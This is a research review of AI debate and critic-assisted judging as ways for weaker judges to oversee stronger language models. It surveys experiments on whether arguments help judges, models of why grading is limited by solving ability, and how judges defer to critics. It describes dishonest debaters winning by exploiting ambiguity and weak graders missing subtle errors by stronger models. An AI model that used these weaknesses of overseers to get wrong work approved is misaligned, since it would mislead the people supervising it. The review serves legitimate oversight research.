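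Kenton and colleagues attribute the flatter trend to the judge depending less on the debaters when it isn't missing a text. If a judge ignored the speeches and picked the answer it already believed, its accuracy would be the same whoever was debating. Over many questions, each debater would get the side the judge favours about half the time, so all of them would win about half their debates and end up with the same rating. The real judge paid some attention to the speeches, but on closed tasks it behaved more like this hypothetical judge.

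If the same imaginary judge knew most of the answers, it would also pick the debater with the correct side most of the time, however badly that debater argued. The finding that the truth is easier to defend on closed tasks may therefore result as much from the judge's own knowledge as from the debate.

The tournament is also limited because it had only opening speeches, which cannot show how well a model refutes an opponent, and because its main judge was as capable as the best debater. When Gemini 1.0 Pro judged instead, the results were broadly similar, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models tend to prefer text written by models in their own family.

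### The judge's mistakes

Accuracy scores don't show whether the debaters or the judge caused a debate to fail. Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong verdict, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 from TruthfulQA.

In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a reasoning error. In the other, the honest debater had argued poorly. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. Each wrong option was just the correct chain of reasoning with statements negated, so a judge who compared it carefully with the premises could have found the flaw, though perhaps not while having to answer at once.

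The failures on TruthfulQA were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. In two cases the honest debater argued badly, and in two the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. The judge made a logical error in one case, and one question could not be settled without outside information.

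In the logic debates, the opponent usually raised the right objection but the judge didn't use it, so a better debater would not have helped much. The ambiguous questions had two defensible readings, which makes it doubtful that the judge was wrong at all. Because the sample contains only mistakes by the strongest judge, it can't show how common each type of failure is or whether GPT-3.5 failed for the same reasons.

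### Other tests on the same kind of question

Khan and colleagues report in an appendix that they tried debate without a hidden text before settling on the reading task. They first used GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Debate did worse than GPT-4 alone on nine of them and better only on TruthfulQA, possibly because its questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, which an opposing debater can point out.

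GPT-4's score alone was a demanding baseline. It was the best result from several prompting methods, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, whereas the judges in the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 also scored above 70% on all ten benchmarks before any debate, which left limited room to improve.

Khan and colleagues then tried harder questions from GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40% even with examples and step-by-step reasoning. But the debaters were also GPT-4, and Khan and colleagues found that they didn't know enough to build a persuasive case. They describe this as an anecdotal observation and give no score for it. The same problem can arise on any closed task, because a question hard enough for the judge to need help may also be too hard for the debaters to give any.

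In the final experiment, Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4, a more capable model. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone, for instance on MMLU. The researchers hypothesized that it was too poor at weighing arguments, and they recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

Skilled lying probably does not explain these failures. On sets like MMLU, debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded or admitted to errors in the solution they were supposed to defend. Changing the prompt did not stop this, and one small rewording of the instructions for consultants led them to concede on another 3% of questions. Such concessions help the judge, but debate still did no better than direct answering.

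Later in 2024, other researchers repeated the comparison on mathematics alone. They took GSM8K problems and generated 100 wrong answers with supporting solutions, so that each question had a correct and an incorrect option. Four models judged, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and seven debated, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each debate had a single round. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat direct answering. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

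The ratings also suggest that persuasiveness is a poor measure of ability on such questions. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, and GPT-4o as a judge ranked itself fifth. Both GPT judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, though it is much weaker at mathematics. Some of this looks like bias towards related models, since Llama 2 7B ranked a larger Llama model first, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o ranked an older model above itself. If the stronger model isn't the more persuasive one, the lack of a relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy is weak evidence about what would happen with more capable debaters.

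All of these results come from models that are now far behind current ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strong side in the largest study, would be a weak judge today. Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues have since run experiments with much newer models. A related write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes earlier findings on this kind of task as small or null and examines when adding a critic gives the judge a better basis for rewarding an answer. Its experiments compare direct answering, consultancy and full debate with a debate that stops after the opening speeches, so the effect of the rebuttals can be measured.

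## Why arguments add little when the judge already has the question

A judge that can only guess about a hidden story has little accuracy to lose by listening to a debate. On a closed task, the judge may already know most of the answers, and the debaters can persuade it to abandon some of the correct ones.

### Corrected and overturned answers

Let *a* be the judge's accuracy in direct answering, *r* the share of its wrong answers that debate corrects, and *m* the share of its right answers that debate overturns. The change in accuracy is

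gain = (1 − a)r − am

so debate helps only if

r / m > a / (1 − a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that debate corrects 60% of a judge's wrong answers and overturns 20% of its right ones. A judge that starts at 50% accuracy gains 30 points, loses 10 and ends at 70%. One that starts at 75% gains 15 points, loses 15 and stays at 75%. One that starts at 90% falls to 78%. The debates are equally good in all three cases, but the better judges have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose.

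For a single judge on a single set of questions, the formula only restates the measured results. It predicts how another judge would do only if *r* and *m* stay the same, which they probably don't. A judge with 50% accuracy on two-option questions may be guessing, and a lucky guess is easy to overturn. At 90% accuracy, a judge's right answers are probably harder to overturn, and its few mistakes may be on questions that are hard to explain.

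Carro and colleagues' before-and-after scores show how much the starting point matters. A rise in overall accuracy gives a minimum for *r*, and a fall gives a minimum for *m*, but neither is enough to determine both values. The minimum for *r* assumes that debate overturned no correct answers, and the minimum for *m* assumes that it corrected no wrong ones.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | r/m needed to break even | What the change implies |
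|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.7 | At least 28% of wrong answers corrected |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 | At least 37% of wrong answers corrected |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5.8 | At least 7% of right answers overturned |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 2.6 | At least 34% of right answers overturned |

People's initial accuracy was so low that debate could have helped them even if it had overturned their right answers at a somewhat higher rate than it corrected their wrong ones. If it overturned 30% of their right answers, it must have corrected about 49% of their wrong ones. A judge with the same two rates that started at 85% accuracy would have lost about 18 points. The larger gain for people is therefore weak evidence that they weigh arguments better than models do.

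A gain near zero can also mean two different things. Either the debate changed few answers, or it changed many and the changes cancelled out. Carro and colleagues' experiments with assigned beliefs contain an example of each. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely moved after either debate or consultancy. After debate, judges told to hold a true belief went from 91% to 93%, and those told to hold a false one went from 13% to 8%. After consultancy, the first group fell from 92% to 75% and the second rose from 11% to 21%. A single advocate moved the judge in both directions, whereas two opposed advocates left it slightly more attached to its assigned belief. (The instruction to stay in character may account for some of that.)

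### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why debate might correct too few answers on closed tasks, or overturn too many. They make different predictions:

- The judge has little headroom. Debate should then help more on questions that are harder for the judge, as long as the debaters still know the answers.
- No verified evidence enters the transcript, unlike in the reading experiments. Debate should then help on the same questions if the judge gets some claims that it can rely on without trusting either side.
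- Checking an argument takes the same skill as solving the problem. The judge should then fail mostly on questions that it would also get wrong alone, which are the ones where it needs help.
- Developers train models to answer questions and not to adjudicate between arguments. Practice at judging should then improve verdicts even if the judge learns nothing new about the subject.
- Debaters trained for honesty argue badly for false answers. The results should then change if the debaters are willing and able to lie.

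Honesty training doesn't explain the small gains well, because a debater that lies poorly should raise *r* and lower *m*. Kenton and colleagues list this training as a limitation and suggest repeating their study with models trained only to be helpful.

Honesty training could hide a benefit of debate by making the debaters' positions less distinct. Carro and colleagues worried that a debater defending a false statement would drift towards restating the true one, leaving the judge nothing to choose between. They therefore required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted a broader true or false view of the topic. The results for model judges were still mixed, so drift was probably not the main problem in that study.

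### Whether a judge can grade what it cannot solve

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically the idea that checking an answer requires solving the problem. The judge in the model has no answer key. It works out its own answer in private and approves a proposed answer only if the two match.

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers and the judge solves it with probability *c*. The judge then approves a correct answer with probability *c*. It approves a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues measure grading ability by the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

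AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

The formula gives an AUC of 0.5, which is chance, when *c* is 1/*k*, meaning the judge is only guessing. If the judge and the model it grades tend to make the same mistakes, the true AUC is lower than the formula's value, so Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound.

With two options, as in most debate experiments, the formula reduces to AUC = *c*, so such a judge grades exactly as well as it answers alone. In a debate it would pick the answer it had already reached, so *r* and *m* would both be zero and the arguments would make no difference. Debate can help only to the extent that real judges depart from this model.

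Chen and colleagues tested the ceiling by having Claude Sonnet grade answers from a smaller model, Claude Haiku. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet alone solved 27%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Its grades had an AUC of 0.49, so they were no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On factual questions, Sonnet solved 57% and its AUC was 0.74, just under the ceiling of 0.78. On GPQA Diamond, it solved 63% and its AUC was again 0.74, against a ceiling of 0.75.

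The one exception to the ceiling was Haiku judging GPQA Diamond, where it reached an AUC of 0.79 although its solo accuracy implied a maximum of 0.69. The GPQA figures may be inflated because they include comparisons between answers to different questions. A judge can score above chance on such comparisons just by noticing which questions look easy, since easy questions have more correct answers. On the factual questions, comparing only answers to the same question lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.86 to 0.74.

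But Haiku may also have followed worked answers that it could not have produced itself. That would be good news for debate, which depends on a judge being able to do this. The results are consistent with both possibilities.

Solving some of the questions isn't enough to grade well either. Three small open models solved between 26% and 42% of GPQA Diamond on their own, where guessing gives 25%, but all three graded at about chance.

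In Chen and colleagues' main tests, the judge was stronger than the model it graded, so the tests are better evidence about hard questions than about strong opponents. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers both. In that study, 15 models, from 2-billion-parameter open ones up to GPT-4o, graded one another's solutions to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

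Overall, models that solved more problems were better graders, but the relationship depended on difficulty. On medium problems it was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts on average, grading accuracy levelled off at about 65% (chance is 50%). On hard problems in the other two areas, more capable models were hardly better graders than less capable ones.

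Zhou and colleagues also found that when a grader wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its written reasoning contained a mistake in its own attempt at the problem 39% of the time. This is direct evidence that models often grade by solving the problem themselves, as Chen and colleagues assume, but it leaves most of the wrong rejections unexplained.

Graders caught far fewer wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Solutions by weak models often contained contradictions, which are easy to spot, while strong models were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. A judge working alone will therefore probably get worse at catching errors as the models it supervises improve, unless something else points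 the errors out.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar link in a task closer to debate, choosing the better of two responses. The experimenters split the queries by whether a model could repair a flawed response by itself or needed a user's feedback. The same model then judged pairs of responses written by a smaller model, and was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on the queries where it had needed feedback.

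### When checking is easier than solving

Olympiad proofs seem a good place to look for the opposite result, since a reader can follow a proof without being able to invent it. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by leading models to recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps as right or wrong, and 29 models then marked the same steps.

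Weak models marked nearly every step as correct. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the faulty ones. GPT-5's scores imply about 94% and 79%. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally better at grading them, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a grader may need some minimum ability to solve them.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that verifying tends to be easier than solving. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded their own solutions, they usually graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing them. But if 60% of the steps in a solution are right, a grader that approves every step without reading it is also correct on 60% of them. To do better, it only has to reject more faulty steps than correct ones, which is much less than a judge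 would need to do to supervise a stronger model.

More reasoning before the verdict also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's score on the steps from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts from a smaller model in the same family barely helped. Some of the apparent lack of skill in debate judges may therefore come from too little time to reason, although reasoning first didn't help the older judges tested by Kenton and colleagues.

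Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it depends on the kind of question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes factual from computational cases. In the factual case, recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it. In the computational case, finding a solution may take a long search while checking it takes a few steps. A judge that couldn't recall a fact may recognise it when a debater states it, so a debate could help without any verified evidence, but there is no such shortcut for a long deduction.

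*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that choosing between options is easier than verifying a single answer. Someone who can verify answers can choose by checking each option, but someone who can't may still be able to choose by ruling out an implausible one. In most debates on closed tasks, the judge only has to choose between two answers. This raises the judge's unaided score, so debate can add less.

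Some tasks are instead harder to check than to do, especially if they have many correct answers. It is easy to draw two networks with different structures, but it can be hard to prove that two large networks someone else drew are different.

Chen and colleagues exclude from their model any task where the judge has a rubric, outside evidence or a quick local check, such as checking the units, trying an extreme value or reading one step of a proof. These exclusions matter because debate is meant to reduce a large question to a small check of this kind. None of the grading studies gave the judge an opponent who could point to the faulty step, so they show how much a judge can do alone with a solution but not how much a good objection would add.

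Elasky and colleagues added a critic on programming problems and grid puzzles where the judge saw everything. The critic could offer an input on which the program fails, or an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong. Debate beat open consultancy in three of their five model pairs. In those three, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in open consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. In the formula's terms, the critic raised *r* and left *m* about the same, though relative to open consultancy, not to the judge's own attempt at the problem. The effect appeared only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

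### Which explanations survive

Having little room to improve makes gains harder, but it can't explain the results by itself. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started within half a point of each other, yet one gained 5.6 points (p = 0.044) and the other lost 6.3 (p = 0.068). Neither result is strong alone, but if room to improve were the whole explanation, both models should have had similar results. Gemma-3-4B had more room to improve than either and did far worse, ending near the 50% expected from guessing.

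It is also easy to misjudge how much room a judge has to improve. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet's accuracy was 84% counting only the questions it finished within its length limit, but 63% when unfinished ones counted as wrong. To raise the accuracy of a judge that starts at 84%, debate must correct wrong answers at more than five times the rate at which it overturns right ones, compared with 1.7 times for a judge that starts at 63%.

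The effect of lacking verified evidence is harder to assess. Comparing GPQA with and without its article doesn't isolate it, because the article also tells the debaters the right answer. The results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that claims the judge can check are enough, even without a hidden text. But whether the judge can check a claim depends on its skill. For example, a counterexample is decisive only for a judge who can trace the program. Verified quotations may have worked so well in the reading experiments because checking them took no skill.

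A judge that ignores a correct objection may be unable to check it, or may never have learned to use objections, and it is difficult to tell which. The grading studies favour the first explanation, since models are worse at grading questions they can't solve. The logic puzzles favour the second, since Gemini 1.5 Pro often failed to use correct objections that it could have checked against the premises, but that evidence comes from only 12 debates.

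In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on the human reading experiments, argues that models are not yet good at judging or debating. He expects competitive results to require investment on the scale of current training on human feedback. If he is right, the results so far reflect the models' lack of training in debating and judging more than the debate method itself.

Two experiments would help to separate the explanations. One is to train a judge on debates. If its verdicts improved while its solo accuracy stayed the same, that would point to a lack of practice. The other is to keep the judge and the questions fixed and add a program that certifies individual steps, such as a calculator or a proof checker, as the quotation checker did for the stories. If accuracy in debates then rose well above both direct answering and the judge's accuracy with the program alone,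 the obstacle would be the difficulty of checking claims. Using harder questions would not separate the explanations, because it would increase the room for improvement, the skill needed to check an argument and the chance that the debaters are wrong at the same time.

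## When a critic helps a weaker judge

A critic with no hidden facts to offer can still tell the judge where to look for a mistake. After Kenton and colleagues found small gains or none, Elasky and colleagues measured how much this guidance helps.

### A critic that may agree

In Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debates, a strong model writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reasons about the solution and decides whether to agree with it, a choice the second debater doesn't have in open debate. The two copies then write two rounds of rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The prompt for programming tasks describes the session as a collaborative code review and warns the critic that it loses if it disagrees with a solution the judge finds correct.

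Elasky and colleagues compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic, and with two simpler conditions. In solution-only judging, the judge sees the problem and the solution but no arguments. In the other, the judge also reads the critic's opening statement, but there are no rebuttals. The judge assessed the same solutions in every condition, with few exceptions.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid if every cell was right. The debater and judge in each of the five pairs came from the same model family.

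| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over open consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
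| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

### Macro-F1

Unlike accuracy, macro-F1 penalises a judge who simply approves everything when the proposer is usually right. Let *A* be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, *R* the number of wrong ones that it rejects, and *E* its total number of mistakes. Then

macro-F1 = A / (2A + E) + R / (2R + E)

The first term reflects success on correct solutions and the second success on wrong ones. Each can contribute at most 0.5.

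Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because *R* is zero. Another judge accepts 50 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones. It is also 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.67. A gain of 14 points is a rise of 0.14 in macro-F1.

### Where the gains came from

Debate gave significantly better verdicts than open consultancy in the first three pairs in the table. The experiment used only 120 grid puzzles, so the estimated gains on them are imprecise. The 95% interval for the Gemini pair runs from 6 to 23 points. For the two pairs without a significant gain, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement smaller than 3 to 5 points.

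In the three successful pairs, judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. Mistaken approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, and by more as a share of wrong solutions. By the paper's error counts, Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. On the grids, Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from about 49% to 22%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 70% but was still 47%. Rejecting more wrong solutions is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because a mistaken approval rewards bad work.

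More text from the stronger model was not enough to produce the effect. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming tasks, the larger Qwen pair's score did not change significantly and the smaller pair's fell by 5.6 points.

About half of the larger Qwen pair's gain depended on instructions that told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace the code for itself and look for a failing input. With a simpler prompt, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate stayed about the same. That reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues regard as the more reliable estimate. The original instructions seem to have encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, both debaters correctly described a working program, but the judge rejected it over a bug that the previous line of code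 made impossible. The researchers did not repeat the grid puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those gains may also depend on the prompt's wording.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a judge to gain from a critic: the critic classifies solutions better than the unaided judge, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

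The results matched the critic's advantage over the judge. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, including the two where debate made no difference, so that alone isn't enough. The critic's scores in the table below are calculated from the paper's counts of the critic's correct and incorrect stances.

| Pair and task | Judge with the solution only | Critic's own stance | Judge after full debate |
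|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemini pair, grids | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Opus pair, grids | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss pair, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Smaller Qwen pair, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A critic helped the judge on a programming problem that asked for a tree (a branching network) of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The proposer's program ruled out only sums below *n*, so it would try to build a tree of three nodes with a sum of 3, although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and a trivial case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic brought up the lower bound. The judge rederived it, tried the case with three nodes and rejected the program.

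A critic's correct objection can also fail to change the verdict. In a gpt-oss debate, the program should have printed 1 for an input of 0, but printed 4. The critic identified this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then made a table of checks in which it wrongly credited the program with a special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To find out how common this behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' written reasoning. Among correct verdicts in the three successful pairs, the judge had done some checking of its own in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair and condition. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, but the gpt-oss drop is too large to be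 explained by small labelling errors.

The evidence that the critic's advantage matters is stronger than the evidence that checking does. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic had little or no advantage and the judge checked less, so it is impossible to tell whether more checking would have helped. When the gpt-oss judge checked less, its score did not fall. A critic that is no better than the judge overall might still help if it notices different mistakes and the judge can confirm them. Five pairs are too few to test this, and the researchers present the role of the critic's advantage only as a hypothesis that fits their results.

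They recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. This is practical when correct answers are expensive but obtainable. It is much harder for research plans and other work that nobody can grade reliably, where debate would be most useful.

### Mathematics, and a harder comparison

The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, explains that the researchers had left out mathematics because models in pilot debates often reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. A critic could then validly object to a step and lead the judge to reject an answer marked correct. The problem persisted on olympiad questions from the previous few months, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it.

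The June 2026 version nevertheless added three sets of olympiad problems, scored by their final answers. It also reported macro-F1 for every condition.

| Pair, on mathematics | Open consultancy | Solution only | Critic's opening, no rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss pair | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Smaller Qwen pair | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

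Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and by 6.4 for gpt-oss. Compared with judging from the solution alone, debate helped the larger Qwen pair by only about 5 points and gpt-oss not at all, and the smaller Qwen judge did 5 points worse. In these pairs, the judge's verdicts got worse when a proposer defended its own answer, and adding a critic reversed some or all of that loss.

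For the three pairs that gained on code and grids, debate also beat solution-only judging, by 15 to 19 points, but the reason can differ from why it beat consultancy. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it accepted about 65% of correct grids and 41% of wrong ones. After a debate, it accepted 99% and 47%. Debate made it much better at recognising correct answers, but slightly more likely to accept a wrong one. Debate made this judge more sceptical only in comparison with consultancy, after which it accepted 70% of the wrong grids.

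Solution-only judging seems the fairer baseline for testing whether arguments help, because a developer can always show the judge an answer without asking its author to defend it.

The versions count successes differently. The May paper and the first post report gains in three of five pairs. The June post counts each pair on each type of task separately, and reports gains in five of eight cases and no effect on "the other two", although three cases remain. The three without a significant gain are gpt-oss on code and the smaller Qwen pair on both code and mathematics. These three cases involve only two model pairs, which may explain the error.

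The gpt-oss results also complicate the June post's summary that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. The researchers report that the same judge benefited from debate in mathematics but not in programming, so any such threshold must depend on the task.

### The earlier negative results

In a February 2026 post, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with smaller models. Across 16 combinations of task, models and format, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every case, showing the judge only the solutions worked at least as well as adding arguments.

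Some of these debates had two proposers, who each wrote a solution and could both be right or both be wrong. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5-nano judged solutions by GPT-5-mini. It endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancies and 90% after debates. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after debates and 62% after consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako thought that two confident opponents made the judge think one of them must be right. They later dropped the format because each proposer was judged only on its own answer and so had no reason to engage with the other.

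Another explanation, given in the May paper, is that many tasks had faulty tests or ambiguous instructions. In one, a program had to produce a value for each day in a range that included both endpoints. Both debaters produced ten values for 1 to 10 January and the judge approved, but the test expected nine. That verdict counts as a mistaken approval, although the judge was arguably right. An automated audit flagged 57% of the 1,140 tasks. However, the February post describes its tasks as already cleaned once, so it is unclear how much of the 90% is due to faulty tests.

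The format with one proposer did not do well in February either. On an easier predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the GPT-5-nano judge's accuracy was 72.6% after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. When each debater wrote four drafts of a speech and used the best, debate led consultancy by 80.1% to 75.0%. Between February and May, the researchers changed the models and tasks, and replaced accuracy with macro-F1 as the main measure. They had good reasons to drop saturated or badly labelled tasks, but with so many changes it is hard to say which one produced the better result.

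### Whether the judge checks or defers

A judge who copied the critic's stance would have scored about as well as the actual judges in the three successful pairs. For the larger Qwen pair, copying would have scored 0.86, slightly above the judge's 0.83 after full debate. Elasky and colleagues accurately describe the judge as importing the critic's signal, but this leaves open how much the judge contributes.

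The June post compares judges' recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall is the share of a given kind of case that a judge identifies correctly. (The post doesn't specify whether its figures cover correct solutions, wrong ones or both.) When the critic was wrong rather than right, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for the larger Qwen judge, from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smaller Qwen judge. The researchers conclude that the judge was probably mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it, although its prompt told it to verify the solution itself.

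This is hard to reconcile with the May paper's finding that the larger Qwen judge did its own checking in at least 94% of its correct verdicts. Both may be true if the judge retraces the critic's argument and nearly always agrees with it. In a transcript, that would look like checking, but it would offer little protection against a mistaken critic.

The drop in recall doesn't prove that the judge deferred to the critic, though. Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge would do worse even without a critic, and recall would have fallen to zero if the judge had always deferred. A better test would compare the judge's verdicts on those same questions with and without the critic.

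A rerun with a stronger judge also suggests that the judge defers to the critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. With only the solution, it scored 0.80 and the smaller judge scored 0.66, but after debate the two scored almost the same, 0.84 and 0.83. If the judge were adding much to the critic's view, the stronger judge should have finished further ahead after debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy also shrank to 3.3 points with the stronger judge, and to a non-significant 1.9 when the simpler prompt was used as well.

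The critics erred mostly by approving wrong solutions. The Gemini critic approved about 22% of them, and the Opus and gpt-oss critics approved about half. Critics rarely objected to correct grids but objected more often to correct programs, sometimes because they traced the code incorrectly. One critic skipped a step that updates a counter, concluded that the program gave the wrong output, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. A judge who can't run the code may find such a trace convincing.

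Using one model family for all three roles could make this worse. *Pramana* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models. When two of them both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they came from the same family. A critic from another family might notice mistakes that the proposer and judge both miss. But models from the same family may follow each other's explanations more easily. When a reader raised both possibilities, Elasky and colleagues said they expected shared blind spots to matter more and planned to test this.

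### What rebuttals add

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of debate's benefit. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not differ significantly. Before the rebuttals begin, the judge has already seen the solution, the critic's stance and the reasons for it.

Leaving the rebuttals out saves money. Once the proposer had written its solution, a full debate between copies of Opus 4.6 cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for a single critique and a verdict. For the Gemini pair, the costs were $0.49 and $0.13.

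Rebuttals influenced the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more but didn't help it. On the programming tasks, they led it to approve 104 solutions that it would otherwise have rejected and to reject 28 that it would have approved. Together, these changes left its error rate almost unchanged. In mathematics, its macro-F1 was 5 points lower with rebuttals than without.

Nobody had trained these models to debate, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether training would make the later speeches more useful.

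### Julian Michael's objections

Julian Michael, who had worked on the human reading experiments, raised two objections in a comment on the post. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate. If consultancy makes a judge approve more often, the judge's macro-F1 can fall even if the judge is no worse at telling right from wrong.

Michael illustrated this with two judges who guess at random. One approves half of the solutions and scores 0.5, and the other approves 90% and scores 0.18 by his calculation. If half of the solutions are correct, the formula that Elasky and colleagues use would give the second judge about 0.40, so the bias is real but smaller than he suggested.

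Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make a related criticism. Macro-F1 also depends on how many of the items are correct, so it can rank two judges differently on different samples. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. An equivalent measure is Youden's J:

J = share of correct solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

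A judge that guesses has an expected J of zero, however often it approves answers. J also measures how much of a real difference in accuracy carries over into the judge's approval rates. If one model is right 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.5 will on average approve the more accurate model's answers 5 points more often.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that macro-F1 has this bias and calculated its size for the larger Qwen pair on code. Their judge approved 86.4% of solutions after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.487 and 0.498, so the bias explains about 1 of the 14 points. They also found significant gains in Youden's J in all five successful cases and published the changes in accuracy that Michael had asked for.

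| Pair and task | Gain in accuracy over consultancy (points) | Gain in balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, grids | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Opus, grids | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Larger Qwen, code | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Larger Qwen, mathematics | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| gpt-oss, mathematics | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| gpt-oss, code | +1.3 (not significant) | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Smaller Qwen, mathematics | +1.5 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |
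| Smaller Qwen, code | +0.6 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |

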